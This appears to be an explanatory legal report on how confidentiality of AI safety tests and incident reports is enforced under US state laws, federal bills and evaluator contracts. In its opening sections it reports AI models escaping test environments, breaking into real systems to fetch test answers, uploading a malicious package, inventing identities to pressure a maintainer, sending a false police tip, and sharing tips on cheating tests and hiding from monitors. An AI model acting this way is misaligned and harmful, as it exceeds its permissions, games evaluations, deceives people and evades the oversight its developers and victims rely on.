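# How secrecy over AI safety tests and incident reports is enforced: contempt, criminal offences and civil penalties

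## What information is kept secret, and who must keep it?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also record what goes wrong when the models are in use. Much of this information stays confidential, but developers rarely hold it alone. Outside evaluators, which test a developer's models or audit its safety practices, see part of it, as do government bodies that run their own tests or receive reports of accidents.

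Several branches of law can be used against someone who discloses confidential AI safety tests or incident reports without permission. A leaker may have to pay damages for breach of contract, courts may punish people who disobey their orders, criminal statutes forbid particular disclosures, and regulators may fine a company or withdraw its licence. Each of these measures applies to only some of the people who hold the information, and each can also silence an engineer or official who has good reason to speak.

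### Models under test that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026 several AI models went beyond the bounds of their tests and attacked real organisations over the internet. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had exploited a previously unknown flaw in software on its own network and reached the internet. They then broke into the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

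Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Irregular, a security firm that runs such tests for several developers, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic stated in its prompt that the model had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the worst case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

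On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case of its own. It had deliberately given agents internet access, and they took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. One agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Irregular and Anthropic could each plausibly claim parts of a transcript from one of the Irregular runs as a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Irregular's business depends on test scenarios like the one in the transcript, and the model's conduct would show Anthropic's rivals what its models can do. The transcript may also create a security risk by exposing the passwords and weak points of a company that never agreed to take part.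 Yet it is of public concern because it is first-hand evidence of how a model behaves when signs appear that its target is real. Anthropic promised to publish one transcript after light redaction and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected.

Anthropic identified its cases on 24 July, notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also got out of one of its tests, as OpenAI (2026) reported the following week. Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* only after the customers concerned had made their own statements, and said it had waited out of respect for their processes. According to a commentary in SC Media, most incident clauses in testing contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement, so other customers may never learn of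 a fault that surfaces in one customer's test.

### Who suffers from a leak, and who from silence

Test questions, answers and methods need to be kept secret for the same reason as exam papers. A model that has met the questions in training can score well without having the skill, and its score then misleads everyone who relies on it. At Hugging Face, the models fetched the answers themselves. But secrecy about methods also makes it harder for readers to judge what a result is worth. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. SecureBio chose to publish that it had four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model, while a voluntary standard for evaluators describes at least 20 as often necessary.

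A leaked test result can hurt the developer by showing rivals what an unreleased model can do, and it can mislead the public if the testing is unfinished. Keeping results hidden harms customers and governments. Evaluators told NPR that there is no standard for what their reports must include, and Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce called transparency "quite poor overall right now".

Some results concern capabilities that could do harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, covers these "capabilities of concern" under a separate heading. A leak could tell attackers which model to use and what to ask it, but a hospital that does not know what attackers can now do will not prepare for it.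 The prompts that drew out the dangerous output mostly help attackers, while the finding alone mostly helps defenders, which is the reason OpenAI gave for publishing early on the Hugging Face break-in.

Silence has done more visible damage with incident reports than with other kinds of secret information. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, and the earliest incident dated from April. In July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police heard of it from Anthropic in October and called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

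OpenAI had not disclosed one incident until Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, described how the company's agents spent roughly two months on a dormant programming wiki, swapping tips on how to cheat in tests and hide from human monitors. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. On 16 September it published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports.

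One argument for keeping incident reports confidential is that a leak can expose a victim's weaknesses before anyone has repaired them. Another is that a developer that expects leaks has reason to write less down. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates models for several developers, sorts the data it holds into four levels of sensitivity. It puts developers' internal incidents in the highest, along with model architectures, training processes and release dates.

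Publishing a security flaw before the software's maker has fixed it helps attackers, but keeping it secret after that mainly hurts users who have not installed the fix. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes how the company reports flaws in other firms' software to the people who maintain it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI told the vendor about the flaw, and its first account described the product only in general terms. An update a week later named the product as Artifactory.

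Model weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model, are a simpler matter. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can call a copy back. Some developers publish their weights, but where a developer has not, the public's interest is in facts about the model and hardly ever in the file itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. A theft of weights is different, because keeping it secret would leave the thief's targets without warning.

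The names of those who report need protection if people are to keep reporting, because an employee risks dismissal and a company risks its reputation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies shared anonymously, and Anthropic did not name the affected parties in its October report because some of them asked it not to. Anonymity makes these accounts harder to check, since outsiders cannot ask the source follow-up questions.

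### Secrecy duties and disclosure exemptions

A law that promises reports will be "confidential" may create either a secrecy duty or a disclosure exemption. A secrecy duty legally obliges a person not to disclose certain information. A disclosure exemption lets an authority refuse a request for records. Under freedom-of-information laws, anyone may request a government body's documents, and the body must hand them over unless an exemption applies, such as one for trade secrets. The exemption gives no ground for acting against an official who sends an exempt document to a newspaper. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to.

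A duty to report requires a developer to give information to an authority, but does not by itself determine what the authority may then do with it. American laws and bills require developers to report "critical safety incidents" by set deadlines, though each defines the term differently. In the European Union, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, incident reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities but not to the public. Many secrecy laws also contain permitted channels, which allow secret information to be shared lawfully with others, such as another regulator.

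A secrecy duty that can actually be enforced has five parts.

1. **The persons bound.** A statute that binds an agency's employees may miss the contractors who work beside them.
2. **The information covered.** A rule can go by label (anything with a confidential stamp), by origin (anything a company filed under a certain law) or by content. An official who repeats the gist of a report over the telephone has handed over no stamped document, and whether that counts depends on the wording.
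3. **The forbidden act and the state of mind.** Some rules forbid only deliberate disclosure, while others also cover carelessness. In May 2026 METR found that a faulty public tool had exposed a database into which its staff had accidentally put sensitive data from unreleased or restricted models. METR concluded that the attackers then probing its systems had not got in. Had they succeeded, a rule against intentional disclosure would still not have touched METR.
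4. **The sanction.** It may be prison, a fine, damages, dismissal or the loss of a licence. A fine that ruins an employee may mean little to a large company.
5. **An enforcer who is able and willing.** Somebody has to prove who leaked, which is hard when forty people had the file. A developer that sues draws attention to the very report it wants to bury, and an agency may not care to see its own staff in the dock.

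A duty that lacks any of these can look strict on paper and leave the person who discloses with little to fear.

### One report, five possible leakers

An imaginary report makes it easier to compare the enforcement tools. Staff at an AI developer find that one of its models helped with a serious cyberattack by supplying working steps that the attacker did not have. They write a confidential report. The developer sends it to an outside evaluator to check the finding and files it with a regulator. The regulator passes it to a second agency, such as the one that defends government networks, and from there a copy reaches a journalist. The developer's employee, the evaluator, the regulator's official, the second agency's official and the journalist could each make it public.

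Each step resembles something that happened in 2026. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI on the wiki, but would not give the date. AISI, which tests models but does not regulate them, briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its incident, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted. OpenAI employees talked to Reuters.

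The employee has signed an employment contract and probably knows the most, including whether managers ignored a warning. The law may treat what the employee reveals as a protected disclosure, which shields the employee from punishment or retaliation. The evaluator also has a contract, and it has a practical reason to be discreet because it needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the access of groups like METR was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". The regulator's official works under whatever secrecy statute governs that regulator. The second agency may have a different statute or none that fits, so the duty of secrecy may not continue to apply once that agency has the document. The journalist has signed no agreement and holds no public office.

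What is disclosed matters as much as who discloses it. The report contains the finding, the prompts, perhaps an unrepaired flaw, the victim's name and the names of the staff who wrote it. A journalist can publish the finding and leave out the rest, but an official who forwards the file to the wrong address discloses everything in it.

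## What do American AI laws do about a leaked report?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires AI developers to file incident reports with the government, and two bills in the US House of Representatives would require such reports nationwide. All five texts give the reports some confidentiality, but their fines fall almost entirely on developers, and none expressly punishes an official or auditor who leaks.

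### Where the five texts stand

Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its official text is the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought its duties were broad and vaguely worded. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They bring the Act into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect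 on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the first of the two federal bills, H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in June. Representative Jay Obernolte of California and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the second, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further step by September. Either bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

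| Text | Status | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Main fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Large developers: up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Effective 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Large developers: up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
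| SB 315 (Illinois) | Effective 1 January 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Same as New York |
| H.R. 9477 (federal) | Introduced June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Nobody named: up to $2 million, each day of a continuing violation separate |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours | Developers: up to $1 million per violation per day |

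### Which events the confidentiality covers

The state laws protect reports of a "critical safety incident", but the definition leaves out much of what happened in the summer of 2026. In New York and Illinois, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that gets out of its test and breaks into a company's database, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, would not meet that part of the definition. California's lawmakers also narrowed their bill, limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an Assembly analysis.

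The imaginary report about a model that helped a human attacker might also fall outside the New York and Illinois laws. Both define catastrophic risk in terms of a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They include cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but when a model only assists a person, they list only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could file the report anyway, but it could not be sure that the exemption from public-records requests would apply, because the exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents and this report might not qualify.

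H.R. 9477 would apply at a much earlier stage. It covers capabilities that could materially speed up attacks on important software, even if no one has used them, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The imaginary report would qualify. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control and also counts assistance with cyber weapons, but it keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for catastrophic harm.

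### Who inside the agency may read a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text of the reporting section on the legal database Counsel Stack. Frontier models are those trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and internal use means use within the developer's business. An incident report on a model that customers are using therefore seems to have no access limit. The reporting form includes a question on whether the incident was associated with internal use, so the office will know which reports the limit covers.

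The limit is probably this narrow because of how the bill changed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments of models used internally. Lawmakers replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and the need-to-know rule protects those summaries.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the rule almost word for word and extends it to the Attorney General, who also receives reports. New York's version, in an amending bill of the New York State Senate (2026), is weaker. It requires the office to take only "all reasonable precautions", where the other two states require all necessary ones, and lets it give access to anyone "authorized to know", which is easier to satisfy than a specific need. The bill also lets the office adopt further regulations,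 so it could tighten access later without new legislation.

Of the five, the FRONTIER Act restricts access most broadly, since it applies need-to-know to incident reports as well as internal-use summaries. H.R. 9477 leaves the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to set procedures that "appropriately protect" sensitive information from unauthorised disclosure. Those procedures might include access logs and staff discipline, or they might be only a memorandum with little practical effect.

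None of the texts sets out a consequence for breaking these rules. The New York and Illinois Acts also state that they create no private right to sue over violations, so a developer whose report leaked could not sue the agency under either Act.

### Requests for public records

All three state laws exempt incident reports from the state's public-records law. This exemption allows officials to withhold a report but does not require them to keep it secret. The difference is visible in Illinois's freedom-of-information statute, which lists every other Illinois law that keeps some record from the public. One entry covers information "prohibited from being disclosed" under the state's Digital Assets Regulation Act, and another covers business information "prohibited from disclosure" under a law on recycling paint. The AI entry comes directly after the one on digital assets but uses the weaker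 phrase "exempt from disclosure", although lawmakers had the stronger wording in front of them.

Illinois protects more kinds of document than the other two states. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes and working papers, if the state obtains them. The Illinois General Assembly made a drafting error when it exempted reports that employees make "under Section 30", because Section 30 preserves other laws and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. New York's law has a similar error. It exempts internal-use assessments filed under section 1421, although developers file them under section 1422. The error remains in the codified version, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Courts would probably correct both errors, since the intention is plain, but someone would first have to litigate.

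At the federal level, H.R. 9477 protects reports from public-records requests better than its rival. Since 2009, any new statute that relies on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for material protected by other laws has had to cite that exemption's paragraph specifically, and H.R. 9477 does. The bill also bars disclosure under "any State or local law" on public records, which protects copies held by state governments.

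The FRONTIER Act bill would have licensed auditors assess the largest developers, and section 5(r) exempts their reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act. The bill has no such exemption for incident reports, though section 4 calls the reporting channel confidential and limits who may read them. Nor does it exempt the unredacted copies that developers must send to the Under Secretary at the Commerce Department when they redact a published document, which are more sensitive.

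A reporter could therefore request an incident report, and the department would have to rely on general exemptions, such as those for classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. These would probably protect a model's technical details, but they might not protect the date of the incident or why it was serious, both of which the report must contain. The omission looks accidental, because a need-to-know rule makes little sense for a document that anyone may request. Even 5(r) is open to challenge, because it cites the Freedom of Information Act as a whole rather than the paragraph that the 2009 rule requires, though a court could still apply 5(r)'s plain words.

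State attorneys general who opt in would also receive the incident reports and the auditors' assessments. The bill lets the Under Secretary set rules for secure transmission but, unlike H.R. 9477, would not override state records laws. The existing exemptions in those laws are poorly suited to these copies.

- **California** exempts reports submitted to its Office of Emergency Services, which is not where the federal copies would go.
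- **New York** exempts reports submitted to the new office, and reports that the office passes on. A copy that its attorney general received from Washington is neither.
- **Illinois** exempts any critical safety incident report "submitted to the Agency or the Attorney General". That might cover a federal copy, if a report that the Under Secretary forwards counts as submitted.

In other states the attorney general would have to argue from general exemptions, which vary.

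The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers to report incidents. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws the Act would override. Reports would then go to the federal government first, and states would receive copies. State exemptions written for reports sent directly by developers would mostly not cover those copies. A state could amend its records law to exempt them, since an exemption imposes no duty on a developer, but each participating state would have to do so separately.

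### When a report moves to a second agency

California and Illinois allow the receiving agency or the attorney general to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The sender must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may send reports to any other governmental entity and may choose whether to consider those risks.

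A report can lose its confidentiality when one agency passes it to another. New York's law keeps a report exempt after its office has passed it on, but only from the state's own records law, so the exemption covers a copy held by the state police but not one held by a federal agency. In California, the legislature answers records requests under a separate statute, the Legislative Open Records Act, which SB 53's exemption does not mention. None of the three states extends its access limit to an agency that receives a report from the first regulator. In the running example, these laws therefore place no rule on the second agency's official, even where the first regulator's official had to follow a need-to-know rule.

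When the Secretary shares information with another federal agency under H.R. 9477, the bill's protections and restrictions on use also apply to that agency. They do not seem to apply to Congress, because the bill takes its definition of an agency from a federal statute that excludes Congress. If a report presents an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. The limit is 30 days for the supplemental reports that developers file as they learn more. The bill contains no separate secrecy rule for those ten people or their staff.

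### Reports as evidence in court

A developer may worry more about a leaked report being used in a lawsuit than about its appearing in a newspaper. H.R. 9477 is the only one of the five texts that would keep reports out of court. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The same protection would cover anything written solely to prepare the report, but not an engineer's earlier notes on the same event. The bill would also stop federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

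The bill has three exceptions. Agencies may use the information to respond to a danger. The Secretary may use it to enforce the reporting duty. And the developer remains liable for the underlying incident if someone can prove it from information obtained independently of the report.

Because the bar applies to the report no matter who holds it, a victim's lawyer who received a leaked copy still could not show it to a jury, which removes one motive for leaking. It is less clear whether a witness the lawyer found only through the leak would count as independent. The bar applies only to proceedings against the developer, so prosecutors could use the report as evidence against the person who leaked it.

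Nothing in the FRONTIER Act, the New York and Illinois laws, or California's reporting section stops the authority that brings penalty cases from basing one on the developer's own report. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives the reports directly and is the only official who can sue for the fines. A developer may well write a shorter report if it could be used against them.

### Who pays the fines

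California can fine a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement or does not follow its own safety framework, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. The penalty clause also covers failure to report an incident. Lawmakers had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York lists the same failures, and Illinois adds failure to commission the yearly audit. In both states, large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the main penalty clauses do not mention these developers.

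New York and Illinois have a second, smaller fine of $1,000 a day that applies to "any person". It punishes operating a large frontier model without a current registration, or with false information in the registration, so it does not apply to an official for leaking a report.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would pay up to $1 million for each day it violated the reporting rules. A report that was 30 days late could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first offence in New York. The Under Secretary must protect the reports, but the bill sets no penalty for failing to do so. An auditor could lose its licence for breaching its obligations under section 5, which arguably include confidentiality, but that penalty applies to the firm and covers only the licensed auditors of the largest developers. Other auditors work under whatever confidentiality terms the developer imposes.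 Illinois also lets developers set the terms, and they may restrict note-taking and copying or require auditors to read documents on the premises.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill lists the people bound by such an order, and anyone who wilfully violates it could face up to ten years in prison. The bill has no comparable clause protecting incident reports.

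### Could the fine in H.R. 9477 reach an official?

H.R. 9477 comes closest to punishing a leaker, though perhaps unintentionally. The Secretary may impose a penalty of up to $2 million "for a violation of this section", and the clause does not specify who must pay. The whole bill apart from its title is one section, so breaking any of its rules could in principle lead to a penalty. Another clause lets the Secretary demand records from "any developer or other person subject to this section", which suggests that people other than developers have duties under it.

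It is hard to find a rule that the leaker has broken. The bill requires the Secretary to set up procedures against unauthorised disclosure, but it does not itself forbid anyone to disclose. An official who ignores the procedures has broken the Secretary's rules, but the fine is for violations of the section. The closest thing to a prohibition is the ban on disclosure under state and local records laws, but an official who reads a report to a journalist over the telephone is not acting under a records law. The second agency's official is in a slightly weaker position, because the bill applies its protections to agencies that receive shared information, but those protections contain no direct ban either.

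The rest of the clause also seems to be written for developers. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence, which makes sense for an overdue report but hardly for a one-time leak. If the clause covered officials, the Secretary would be fining the department's own staff, and it would be odd for the bill not to say so. Courts tend to read penalty clauses narrowly when it is unclear whom they cover, so an official would probably win. An outside evaluator would have an even easier defence, because the bill gives evaluators no duties.

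The bill gives the Secretary a general power to make rules, so the Secretary might try to close the gap with a rule that forbids disclosure outright. But it would be doubtful whether breaking that rule violated "this section", and imposing a $2 million fine on an individual would be a poor way to resolve that doubt. A sentence in the bill stating who is bound and what conduct is forbidden would resolve it.

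### Would a penalty for leaking make developers report more?

The case for leaving out a penalty for officials who leak is that other protections address much of what developers fear. Competitors, reporters and victims' lawyers can all file records requests without inside help. A complete exemption from disclosure blocks those requests, and a bar on using the reports in court removes much of the remaining danger. Leaks by officials may add little to the risk. OpenAI's own employees talked to Reuters about the wiki incident, and a penalty for officials would not have applied to them.

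Supporters can also point out that the law already restricts leaks by officials. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes some disclosures by federal officials a crime, and New York and Illinois expressly preserve duties under other laws. A new offence could make honest officials more cautious. An exemption leaves the agency free to publish when it judges that the public needs a warning, but an official who faced prosecution for a wrong guess might wait for a lawyer's approval before telephoning a hospital about a new method of attack. An employee with a real complaint might not raise it.

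However, an incident report may pass through half a dozen offices, and the general law on leaks differs from one to the next. A developer in California cannot easily work out who would answer for a leak from a legislator's staff. General law may also depend on whether the information is a trade secret, while the damaging part of a report may be simply that a model deceived its developer, which is embarrassing but not commercially valuable. State fines are also low enough that a company expecting to lose a large customer over a leak could rationally keep quiet and risk $1 million. The federal bills would penalise each day of silence, so they depend less on developers trusting that their reports will stay secret.

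There is little evidence yet on which side is right. From 1 January 2027, California's office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. New York's must do so from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Those summaries will show roughly how much developers report, but not what they held back or why. Judging from the texts alone, the missing exemption in the FRONTIER Act looks more urgent than the missing offence, because a records request can expose a report without anyone breaking a rule.

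For now, general law covers leaks that the AI laws don't address. A federal official who leaks a report may be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act and dismissed, and a state official is subject to any rules the state has for its employees. Contracts bind the developer's staff and its auditors, and a court order may bind people who see the report in a lawsuit.

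## Can a contract keep an outside evaluator quiet?

For most outside evaluators, a contract is the main legal barrier to publishing what they learn. The American AI laws set no fine for an evaluator that leaks, so a developer that wants a test kept secret has to require that in a contract. Such contracts work well while the evaluator hopes to be invited back. If the evaluator publishes anyway, a court can do less for the developer than the contract's wording suggests.

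### What evaluators agree to

Developers usually negotiate contracts with outside evaluators one at a time, and the public rarely sees the terms, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). One contract that Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly impose the same restriction on other firms they work with.

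In late 2026 some evaluators began to disclose the conditions they work under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work inside OpenAI, beginning in early December. OpenAI approves each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team works in OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides. OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. Otherwise Transluce keeps editorial control, and it can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

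Apollo Research, another evaluator, has agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

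A rule like the one on employee conversations is easier to enforce than a ban on publishing, because an evaluator cannot disclose information it never received. Illinois's law allows limits on copying, which work similarly.

Other terms restrict where people may work next. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods, which stop someone who has worked in one role from taking certain others for a set time. Evaluators also have their own secrecy rules. METR (2026) applies them to its relationships with developers, its funding and model access. Apollo Research puts every new project at its highest level of secrecy by default, and staff must justify lowering it.

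### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. It also published principles that would let assessors control their findings but give developers time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

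In private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, Reuters reported that month, citing two people familiar with the discussions. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the sources said two measures under discussion were to have company employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar an evaluator stationed at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted.

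Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

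Anthropic's terms became public on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

- **Narrow investigations.** The evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, started here.
- **More information.** The evaluator can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public.
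- **Employee-like access.** The publication rights are similar to those in the middle tier. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under this arrangement, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

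An assessment that METR began before this arrangement shows how much a right to redact can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

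OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, on 16 November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

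### What a developer can do after a breach

Suppose the evaluator in the running example publishes the finding that the model supplied working steps for a cyberattack. The developer could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop publishing. But the evaluator can put a report online in seconds, and a later order cannot undo the disclosure. In June 2020 a US federal judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser. The judge thought Bolton had probably broken his secrecy obligations, but hundreds of thousands of copies had already shipped. An injunction is more useful if the evaluator has published only the finding, because it could still protect the prompts and the victim's name.

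The developer could also claim damages. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss rather than punish, so the developer would have to prove how much money it lost through the disclosure. If a hospital cancelled its subscription, the court would have to decide whether the cause was the leak or the fact that the model helps attackers. A stolen training method would be hard to value because, although it might save a rival months of work, nobody has sold one at a price that a court could use.

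A developer that won a large award might be unable to collect it. METR is well funded for a nonprofit, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But donors gave that money for research, and it is very little compared with the losses that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations could suffer. An individual researcher would have far less. A developer that bankrupted its evaluator would also have to explain why to the public.

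A contract can fix in advance the sum an evaluator owes for a breach, so that the developer doesn't have to prove how much it lost. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. If a developer sets the sum high enough to deter a nonprofit from disclosing, the nonprofit can argue that it is a penalty, and a cautious evaluator may refuse to sign.

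A trade secrets lawsuit reaches further than a contract claim. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an American court can award the owner's losses and the wrongdoer's gains, and can add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The owner can also sue a rival company that acquired the secret knowing that someone had broken a duty to keep it. The Act therefore suits the case developers say they fear most, in which an evaluator takes a training method to a competitor. It suits the running example poorly, because that finding may be damaging without being commercially valuable. The lawsuit could also bring more internal documents into the case, which is why litigants ask for protective orders.

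None of the contractual remedies applies to people who never signed, such as the journalist and the second agency's official in the running example. An evaluator can also lose information without breaking its promise. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run publicly available models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. As far as METR could establish, they took no sensitive information, but its contracts would not have bound a thief who did. An evaluator's employees are easier to bind, because the developer can require each of them to sign, although some laws void such promises where they would prevent a report of wrongdoing.

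Contracts probably protect secrets better between developers than between a developer and an outside evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each member could lose money in a lawsuit and relies on the others to keep its own secrets. An evaluator holds the developer's secrets but has few of its own at stake.

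### When a court took the author's profits

*Snepp v. United States* (1980) is the strongest American example of contractual secrecy. Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled, by six votes to three and without hearing oral argument, that Snepp held his profits in trust for the government.

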